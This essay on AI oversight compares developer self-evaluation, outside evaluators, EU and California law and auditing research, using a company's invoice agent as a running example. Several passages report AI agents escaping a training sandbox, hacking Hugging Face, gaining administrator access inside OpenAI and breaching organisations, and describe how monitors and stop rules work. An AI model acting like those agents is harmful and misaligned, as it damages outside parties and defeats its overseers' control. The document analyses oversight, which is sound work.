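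The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. It can elect a majority of the company's directors. It cannot itself halt a training run, release or deployment, but it could in time replace directors who refused to do so. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

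The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows a general release of a model with a dangerous capability only after an internal governance body has found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The governance body can block such a release by withholding approval, but its members work for Google, and Google's management can change the framework.

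### Hugging Face noticed first

A developer must notice a problem before it can halt anything, and OpenAI did not catch the July attack on Hugging Face when it happened, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, and that the agents spent about two and a half days of that period inside the company's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

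Hugging Face could repair the two flaws that had let the agents in, but it could do nothing about the test at OpenAI. Nobody at OpenAI had a reason to stop the test until the company traced the activity.

OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each piece of work before letting it resume. OpenAI therefore decided both to stop the work and to restart it.

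Earlier that summer, OpenAI paused access to a model already in limited use inside the company. OpenAI had trained it to work on long tasks, and its persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access because the model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed, and it built new tests from those failures. An outside evaluator who had checked only the earlier tests would presumably have missed the failures too.

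### Two pauses and two restarts

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It halted some internal work with the model, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

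OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run on 28 August after adding requirements for its training environments, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. Four days later, it formally designated Astra as its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Under the 2025 framework, that designation would have required a halt unless OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI may well have had good reason to think it had, but no outsider had to agree before training resumed, and OpenAI's account of the August pause does not mention the board committee.

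Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and said the important thing is whether companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios replies that nothing ensures they will. A pause of fixed length would not guarantee enough time, because two weeks might be ample for fixing one fault and far too short for another. Someone has to judge whether the repair is finished, and at OpenAI that is the party that loses from the delay.

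The August changes did include a better rule for stopping a single run. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the model use it covers.

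California alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox during an OpenAI training run on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, as IBTimes UK describes it, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If the August rule applied to this run and the alert went out promptly, the teams should have paused it more than an hour earlier. No court has tested the allegation. If it is accurate, the monitoring worked but the halt came late. Something similar happened at Knight Capital, where warning emails went out before the market opened and nobody acted on them.

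OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company again chose its own condition for restarting, saying publicly that it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

On 18 November, OpenAI published new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order research work to stop, and the model's output then ends within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

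The automatic stop would have dealt with the 20 September case. But an agent can do damage without reaching the internet. California also alleges that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and a trigger that detects only outside connections would miss that. The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, so they do not include the time it takes to notice a problem or decide what to do.

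### Releases held back and a pledge withdrawn

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of its tasks in internal tests. ITPro also gives this reason. The decision protects customers, but it does not by itself stop OpenAI's staff from using the model.

Anthropic had also withheld a model, Mythos, from general release in the spring because of its hacking abilities. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) grants that Anthropic meant to act responsibly, but objects that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives. Anthropic said in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had also halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause came after Anthropic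 disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations. As at OpenAI, the company decided when to stop and when to resume.

Anthropic made these decisions after giving up a stronger commitment. In earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this pledge in version 3, in force since 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

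One argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped while a less careful company carried on, that company might soon have the most advanced model. But the condition also releases each company from its pledge in a close race, when the pressure to skip safeguards is greatest. If two developers adopt the same condition and each believes the other is close behind, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, even if both think their models are dangerous.

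Developers paused in 2026 without having promised to, but all of the pauses were partial, and most of those with a known length lasted only weeks. The developers' managers could also see the damage that had prompted the pauses. A pledge to pause would matter most when a test suggests danger but nothing has gone wrong yet.

### What European law provides

The EU AI Act comes closest to creating a legal right to stop a particular system. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or halt them in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, which is a limited form of override.

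Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. An organisation that has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and tell the provider and the national authority. The article does not require anyone else to approve a restart, although the national authority can order corrections or take the system off the market.

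These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, the furniture company's invoice agent probably won't count as high-risk, so the company may have no legal duty to be able to stop it, even though it spends the company's money. An agent that sorted the company's job applicants probably would count as high-risk, and the duty would then apply.

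The European Commission oversees general-purpose models, which underlie most agents. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts only advise the Commission, so they still have no veto. These powers concern models on the European market, so they are poorly suited to halting a training run in California that goes wrong months before release.

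### What American law and the White House accord provide

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law that followed in 2025, SB 53, focuses on disclosure. In its analysis of a July 2025 draft of SB 53, the California State Assembly noted that the draft did not require developers to keep the ability to shut a model down.

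In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that help establish who counts as an evaluator. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Two months later, Newsom's panel of experts recommended a separate shutdown power, which suggests that evaluators did not already have one.

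New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. An incident like the one on 20 September would be over long before that deadline, so a report can inform the decision to restart a run but comes too late to inform the decision to stop it.

The main federal document is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it and pledged to monitor their systems and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and a company that ignored its auditor's advice would not break any law.

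OpenAI's principles for outside assessment, published a few days earlier, follow the same pattern. Under the principles, evaluators should recommend practical fixes, and their findings may affect a model's safety case, according to *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026). A finding can therefore change the evidence OpenAI weighs, but OpenAI still makes the decision.

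The table brings these arrangements together.

| Arrangement | Who evaluates | Who pays for the evaluation | Who may stop | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal process | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI | The chief executive; the board committee can halt a release | The chief executive, unless the board objects |
| Anthropic's internal process | Staff | Anthropic | Senior management and the board | The same people |
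| Google DeepMind's internal process | Staff | Google | Internal governance bodies and management | The same people |
| Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic | METR, Apollo, Transluce, Accenture and others | METR and Transluce take no fee; Anthropic pays Accenture | The developer | The developer |
| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Mostly the provider | The provider | The organisation using the system, or a national authority | The organisation, unless an authority has intervened |
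| EU rules for general-purpose models | The developer; the Commission or its experts | The developer; the Commission | The developer or the Commission | The developer, subject to the Commission's order |
| California panel's proposal | Licensed auditors | AI companies | The developer; the state in an emergency | A future law would have to say |

No outside evaluator in the table has the power to halt a training run, release or deployment. Among outsiders, only public authorities have such powers, and their existing ones mostly apply after a product reaches customers.

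### California's panel and its lawsuit

Newsom had asked the panel in September to advise on evaluators and on shutting down dangerous models. Its report came out on 18 November. One of the four members was Gillian Hadfield, whose work on licensed private regulators had already influenced this debate.

The panel recommended independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would have to show that they could shut down their own models. If a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, state officials could order an immediate shutdown. The panel also proposed letting the state limit the use of AI to design its successors.

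Newsom had also wanted advice on whether to require embedded evaluators. The panel's recommendations, as listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, focus instead on who chooses and oversees the auditors. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies, as the Gujarat experiment did for factories. Companies would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

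These are still proposals. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". A bill would have to settle what counts as an emergency, how fast a company could appeal, and who decides that the danger has passed. It would also have to cover models whose files anyone can download, because ordering the developer to shut down its servers would not stop copies running elsewhere.

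Two days before the panel reported, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Not all of the 80 cases involved successful attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

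California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though a court might count violations very differently. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

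TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* also reports the more important request, which is for court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices. An injunction could forbid certain tests until OpenAI met conditions set by the court. Someone outside the company would then control the restart, as the FAA did after the Starship explosion. But a contested case can take years, and a judge would need expert help to tell whether a sandbox was secure.

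### The dispute over an evaluator's veto

Developers or legislators could give evaluators a more direct power to halt by granting them a veto over training runs and releases. The argument for a veto starts from the weakness of advice, since a company can read a damning report and still release the model the next day. Hatheway, writing about a proposed federal review that would not necessarily have blocked a release, argued that "merely reviewing a model without consequence does not equate with meaningful oversight". In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution mainly at the plants that the regulator was likely to shut down.

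Publication sometimes prompts action. Hugging Face had no authority over OpenAI, but OpenAI restricted its research models only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and Bonta's suit arose from the same events. A public warning gives customers, insurers and prosecutors information they can act on. It is much less effective when the company can redact the evidence, or when the model is used only internally and no customer can refuse to buy it.

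One objection to a private veto is that its holder would be less accountable than a government. A company can challenge the Commission's order in court, and voters can remove a governor who abuses a shutdown power. If METR vetoed a release, hospitals or software firms that were counting on the model would have nowhere to appeal. The public would also have no influence over METR, although its donors would have some. Legislators could create an appeals process, but whoever heard the appeals would then have the final power over releases.

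A veto would also expose evaluators to more pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are already "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters, even though METR has no power to stop a training run, release or deployment. If an evaluator's refusal could delay a product worth billions, the company's lawyers and investors, and perhaps politicians, would press it to approve. Having the state assign evaluators would help, because the company could no longer replace one that refused, but the company could still make the next evaluation slow and unpleasant.

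An evaluator with the power to halt a release might also learn less. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder to win support for deeper changes. An engineer may be more willing to tell an adviser about a doubtful result than to tell someone who can cancel the project. And an evaluator that approved a release has its own decision to defend if it examines the model again six months later.

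The quality of the tests also matters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results are very informative beyond the settings in which researchers test a model.

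Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and that the evaluator's tests catch 70% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. An evaluator with a veto would block 7 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, or about 2.7 needless delays for each dangerous release prevented. That seems worthwhile if the danger is the sort that California law calls catastrophic, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

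But the veto should be compared with a published warning. If the developer would heed 6 of the 7 correct warnings anyway, and would quickly clear the 19 false alarms by running more tests, the veto prevents only one more dangerous release and causes 19 delays. The veto is worth far more if the developer would ignore most of the warnings, so its value depends largely on how often developers override correct ones. The known cases from 2026 provide little evidence about this, because the companies halted once they understood what had happened. They were slow to notice, though, and if California is right, there was also a delay on 20 September in acting on what had been noticed.

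The Hugging Face attack and the September escape both happened before any release, so a veto over releases would not have prevented them. To intervene, an evaluator would have needed live access to the monitoring and the right to stop a run at night without waiting for a meeting. That narrower power is easier to defend than a veto over products because stopping a run delays the developer, who can usually resume from a saved copy of the model. Withdrawing a deployed model can interrupt the work of thousands of other companies.

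The accountability problem is also smaller if the evaluator's halt expires. For example, a law could let a licensed evaluator stop a run or delay a release for ten days, during which a public authority would have to confirm the halt or let it lapse. The evaluator could act quickly on its technical judgement, and the authority would be accountable for any longer halt. The authority would need staff who understood the evidence, or it would approve the evaluator's halts without being able to judge them. It would also need to control the restart for as long as its order lasted, or the developer could resume the run on the eleventh day without fixing the fault.

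## The case for letting the owner evaluate, and the replies

The finance manager could object to having anyone else evaluate the invoice agent, and much of the software industry would agree with her. She set the agent up, reads its log every morning, and can change its instructions within hours when it makes a mistake. An outside firm would need weeks to learn what she already knows, and would then send her a list of things to fix.

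### "You build it, you run it"

Until 2001, Amazon's website ran as one large program that many teams shared. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Gray in a 2006 interview, *A Conversation with Werner Vogels*, that sharing had left "no clear ownership". Amazon therefore split the program into hundreds of services and gave each to a team that designed, built and operated it. Elsewhere, developers usually handed finished software to a separate operations department and forgot about it. Vogels's rule was "You build it, you run it". He said the rule had greatly improved quality, because developers saw their software working every day and heard from the people who used it.

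An owner picks up knowledge that is never logged. The finance manager may know that the timber supplier always sends two invoices for one delivery, the second for transport. An outside evaluator would probably report the second as a duplicate.

But Vogels's rule combined building with operating, and it didn't leave teams to judge their own success. When a team launched a feature, Amazon measured whether customers found things in fewer steps, and customers could stop buying. The furniture company's suppliers provide a similar check when they complain about a missing payment, but a supplier who gets paid twice may say nothing. Letting the owner evaluate is safest where somebody else will notice errors soon and has a reason to report them.

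The manager can also share her knowledge without doing the evaluation herself. She can tell the evaluator about the transport invoices, and the evaluator can confirm what she says with the supplier.

A developer whose staff test an AI model under their own names may even see slightly better behaviour than its customers will. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who they appeared to be talking to. The models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously, though the differences were small on average.

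### When companies merged testing into development

An owner who evaluates can also fix a problem as soon as she finds it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)* gives a developer's account of working with separate testers. A tester would find a bug and return the code the next day, the developer would send back a repair a few days later, and the tester would find another bug. If five bugs turn up one at a time and each round takes three days, the code spends fifteen days going back and forth, even if each repair takes an hour. The testers had also spent months working on an automated test system, and it was running two weeks after developers joined the project.

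Yahoo went further and removed its testing team. Perry (2015) reports in *Yahoo's Engineers Move to Coding Without a Net* that the main change ran from mid-2014 to early 2015, when Yahoo also switched from releasing code in large batches to releasing it continuously. Two Yahoo executives said the company then had fewer errors and much faster development. In *Coding Without a Net at Yahoo, Part Two*, one of them said the "relative number" of failures caused by software changes fell by about 80%.

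That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Companies that kept their testers object, according to CIOReview, that a company without testers will find fewer defects whether or not fewer exist. The new release schedule may also explain part of the fall. Suppose a team switches from one large release a month, with half of its releases causing a failure, to twenty small releases a month, with one in ten causing a failure. Its failure rate per release has dropped by 80%, but it now has two failures a month instead of one every two months. Each is probably smaller and easier to undo, so the change may still be an improvement. The executives who reported Yahoo's figure had also led the reform, so the figure is itself an owner's evaluation.

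*Quality Experience* (Prechelt, Schmeisky and Zieris, 2018) offers more disinterested evidence, though from only three teams, all building parts of commercial web portals. One team had separate testers, and the other two relied on automated tests, frequent releases and quick feedback from users. Prechelt and colleagues concluded that handing work to testers seemed to hamper this feedback more than it improved quality. They limit the conclusion to suitable kinds of software with a modular design, whose parts can change separately.

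Google kept its specialists. According to the Google Testing Blog (2016), it employed engineers to build tools for automated testing and limited manual checks to new features, typically where several products had to work together. Vogels also described the difficulty of testing whether the services from all of Amazon's teams worked together, and said he had "no simple answers".

These accounts suggest that merged testing works best inside one team's product and worst at the boundaries between products. The invoice agent works across the company's email, accounts and bank. It also cannot reverse a payment to a thief as easily as a web team can withdraw a bad release.

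### Two careless checkers

If the finance manager alone answers for the agent, she can't blame a reviewer for missing an error. If there is a reviewer, she can say that he should have caught the error, and he can say that she should not have sent it to him. Both may then take less care.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made this argument about nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that this could backfire. Each new guard is another possible traitor, guards may count on one another and relax, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

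Suppose a single checker misses 10% of wrong payments. The company adds a second, and each relaxes because it counts on the other, so each now misses 30%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so doubling the number of checkers catches only one more of every hundred wrong payments. The misses are unlikely to be independent, however. By the earlier formula for correlated misses, the pair does worse than the original single checker once the correlation exceeds about 0.05. At 0.31, the value that Song's experiment implied for two models from different developers, the pair would miss 15.5%.

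The result depends on the assumed 30%. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, shows how much. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with cases where each extra guard lowers it by 15% or 5% of what remains. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job.

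| Guards | Each extra guard costs everyone 15 points | Each costs 15% of what is left | Each costs 5% of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even on Sagan's figures, the second guard helps. Bunn thinks the first column is the least plausible, since many sites employ far more than six guards, but he also notes that nobody had public data on how strongly guards affect one another. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's argument and found support for two of his three mechanisms, including the one in which guards relax, but the simulation also had to rely on assumed values.

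Experiments on checking give better evidence. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. For half of them, a robot had already marked about 95% of the defects. These students missed an average of 34% of the five defects the robot had missed, about twice the 16% missed by students working alone. Both groups took their time and looked at almost all of each board, so a company that tracked only reviewing time would not have noticed the difference.

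The robot was still worth having. If those rates hold generally, the robot and a relaxed student together would miss about 1.7% of all defects (5% × 34%), compared with 16% for an attentive student alone.

People do not always relax when someone else checks the same work, either. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images for a rare target, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. When the second person couldn't see what the first had marked, neither made less effort than people working alone, and pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for single searchers. In another experiment, the second person saw marks from a partner who appeared very reliable, and spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for people in the first position. When the marks then stopped appearing, pairs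 still found about 6 of the 9 targets, while people working alone found about 3.

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check a dose of medicine. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's result, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, called the second check "performative at best". One nurse said staff had asked to drop it for oral medicines and managers had refused.

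The hospital studies support the owner's complaint that a second check can become a formality. Cymek's results suggest trying to fix the check, by hiding the first verdict from the second checker, before removing it. The company can also keep the finance manager responsible for every wrong payment, including those the reviewer misses, so that she can't use his review as an excuse.

### Few outsiders, and slow ones

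There are too few AI evaluators to examine every agent, and a good evaluation needs many of them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. He also said that a million documents are as useless to auditors as none, because "these auditors need access to people, primarily". Yet auditors who work beside a company's staff may come to like them too much to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

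Outside checks required by law can also achieve little. A 2021 New York City law required employers to obtain audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*.

Outsiders are scarce, but they don't have to check everything. Suppose the finance manager reviews all 1,000 of a month's payments and reports that 980 were correct, but 20 of those 980 were wrong. An outsider who rechecks 50 of the 980 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one error. If the same thing happens every month, the chance of finding one within three months is about 96%. The owner still does most of the checking, but she risks being caught if she does it badly. The colleges in Gujarat kept auditors honest with similar rechecks. Random rechecking is less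 useful for a new AI model, because an evaluator can't take a random sample of dangers that nobody has listed.

### Fees, reputation and the threat of a lawsuit

An evaluator with a stake in the result can still be careful if it would lose more from a bad judgement than it would gain from a favourable one. Some of the best-known evidence comes from company audits. An auditor who doubts that a client will survive the next year is supposed to issue a going-concern warning. Clients hate these warnings because they can frighten off lenders. If fees for non-audit services corrupted auditors, clients who paid more in such fees should get fewer warnings.

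DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between impaired independence and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. They attribute this to auditors fearing lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than they value the extra income. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also found no link between fees for other services and auditors' warnings among manufacturers in financial trouble, but found that higher audit fees went with more warnings. Perhaps auditors charge more, or do more work, when a client is in danger. Later research on private Norwegian companies again found no sign that auditors with high fees were more lenient.

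Other studies had different results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies which bought more non-audit services from their auditors made more use of accounting adjustments that managers can manipulate. Later research on smaller American audit firms found that dependence on a client's fees was associated with such adjustments before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but not afterwards. That fits DeFond and colleagues' explanation, because the act made the consequences of a bad audit more serious for the auditor.

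A failure to find a link is also weak evidence that none exists. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* notes that the usual measures, including going-concern warnings, may lack the statistical power to detect an effect. Omitting a going-concern warning is also unusually risky for a dishonest auditor, because everybody can see that it was missing once the client goes bankrupt, so the auditor might give way on something less visible instead.

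These studies also compare clients who paid their auditors more with clients who paid them less, so they can't show what would happen if someone else paid. The Gujarat experiment tested that, together with other reforms, and false readings fell sharply. The audit research is a good reason not to assume that Accenture's other business with Anthropic will distort Faculty's findings, but it gives little support for letting Anthropic evaluate itself.

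Liability might also lead owners to hire outside evaluators. Suppose an evaluator costs the furniture company £3,000 a month and prevents £10,000 a month in losses. If the company bears all those losses, it has good reason to hire the evaluator even if no law requires it. If 80% of the losses fall on suppliers and customers, the evaluator saves the company only £2,000, so the company won't hire one. Making the company liable for all the losses would restore its reason to hire the evaluator.

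Even full liability does not always lead a company to take precautions. Knight Capital stood to bear its own trading losses, yet it did not connect the limit that could have stopped them. The person who decides also may not be the one who pays. A large loss would hurt the furniture company's shareholders more than its finance manager.

### Work that nobody measures

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, examines how people divide their attention between several tasks when an employer can measure only some of the results. Its best-known example is a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores, who may stop teaching whatever the tests leave out.

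The finance manager has the same problem if she both runs the agent and evaluates it. Her savings appear in the accounts every month, but a wrong payment may stay hidden for a year. If a bonus pays her £30 for each hour she spends cutting costs and nothing for checking, she loses £30 for every hour she spends checking instead. This could lead even an honest manager to check less, and a larger bonus would make the problem worse.

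One remedy in the model favours letting the owner evaluate. The company could stop paying her for savings and give her a flat salary, which would remove her reason to neglect the checking. The other remedy is to divide the work, giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure and another person the rest. Holmström and Milgrom also found that, in their model, two people should never share responsibility for the same task, which supports the owner's preference for clear responsibility. But one person could still run the agent while another evaluates it, because those are different tasks.

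A flat salary could work for a manager but is much harder to imagine for an AI developer, whose income depends on releasing models and whose staff often own shares. The same incentive model also implies that an evaluator should not be paid for each error caught, since the evaluator would then hold up every doubtful invoice and ignore the resulting delays.

### Two advocates or one neutral inquirer

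Supporters of independent evaluation usually want a neutral evaluator. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argue in *Advocates* (1999) that two people with opposite interests can sometimes uncover more than a neutral person can.

Suppose the company has to decide whether to raise the agent's daily payment limit, lower it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for raising it, such as late-payment charges, and for lowering it, such as near misses with forged invoices. If both kinds turn up, they cancel out and the limit stays. Searching for either kind takes £10 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The company can't tell how hard anyone searched, so it can pay people only according to the decision.

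If the company pays one inquirer whenever the limit changes, searching one side gives him a 40% chance of being paid. Searching both gives him a 48% chance (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because a second discovery can cancel the first. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so he will do it only if the payment is at least £125. The company would then pay £60 on average for £20 of effort. Paying him when the limit stays the same would be no better, since he could earn that payment without searching.

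With two advocates, the company pays one if the limit rises and the other if it falls. Each is paid with probability 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, so a payment of about £42 covers the £10 search. The company pays each £10 on average, or £20 in total. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus for changing the limit would persuade a single inquirer to search both sides.

This gives the owner a proper role as an advocate. The finance manager can argue for her agent as strongly as she likes, provided that someone else has an equal reason to find its faults and a third person decides. If no one argues the other side, she ends up judging the agent she is advocating for.

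The basic model assumes that nobody can hide what they find. Dewatripont and Tirole also consider advocates who conceal unfavourable evidence, which can lead to the wrong decision. This is a serious problem when the owner keeps the log, because the contest will favour the owner unless the opposing advocate has direct access to it. The opponent must also be able to spend enough on the search for evidence, and an AI developer can usually outspend its critics.

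### When each side is right

Four conditions do most to decide which arrangement is better.

| Condition | Favours the owner as evaluator | Favours a separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Small, and easy to reverse | Large or permanent |
| Quality of the work | Shows quickly to people outside the team | Hard to measure, or visible only after years |
| Knowledge lost in handing over | A great deal | Little, or the owner can pass it on |
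| Who bears the harm | Mostly the owner | Mostly other people |

An agent that drafts descriptions for the furniture company's website meets all four conditions for letting the owner evaluate, so a separate evaluator would mostly add delay. The marketing team can correct a bad description in a minute, customers will complain if a table turns out to be the wrong size, and the company loses the sale.

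The choice is less clear for payments. The company bears most of the loss, which favours letting the owner evaluate, but it may never recover money sent to a thief, and a duplicate payment can go unnoticed for months. Handing evaluation to someone else also loses little knowledge, because the finance manager can explain the odd habits of a few suppliers in an afternoon.

The conditions conflict when a developer wants to release a powerful AI model. A serious failure could do permanent harm, mainly to strangers, and nobody can reliably measure how safe the model is. But the developer's staff know far more about the model than an outsider can learn in a few weeks. Boeing's engineers also knew more about the 737 MAX than the FAA did, and some of that knowledge never reached the regulator. The developer's knowledge is a reason to make its staff testify and open their records to the evaluator,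 but it does not justify letting the developer decide alone whether the evidence is good enough.

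## Assigning the roles in a company that deploys an agent

The furniture company could let the finance manager run the invoice agent and have other people evaluate it. It would then have to decide who does what, preferably before a forged invoice arrives.

### The Three Lines Model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, has a standard scheme for dividing up such work, called the Three Lines Model. It began in 2013 as a way to explain how internal auditors relate to everyone else, according to Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*. The current version dates from 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026). Its three lines are:

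- First line: management, which owns the risk and designs and operates the controls.
- Second line: specialists who support, monitor and challenge management.
- Third line: internal audit, which checks whether the whole arrangement works and reports to the board.

The finance manager and her agent belong to the first line. The reviewer belongs to the second if he reports to someone outside her department, such as an operations director. The company is too small to employ internal auditors, so suppose its directors hire an outside firm as the third line. The firm's auditor can still learn about suppliers' odd habits from the finance manager. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) tells boards that independence from management does not mean complete isolation.

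The reviewer is less independent than the auditor. The IIA's (2020) edition of the model, since updated, described second-line roles as "never fully independent from management". The operations director also benefits when the agent saves money, and he could pressure the reviewer. The company can reduce this risk by letting the reviewer take disputes straight to the board.

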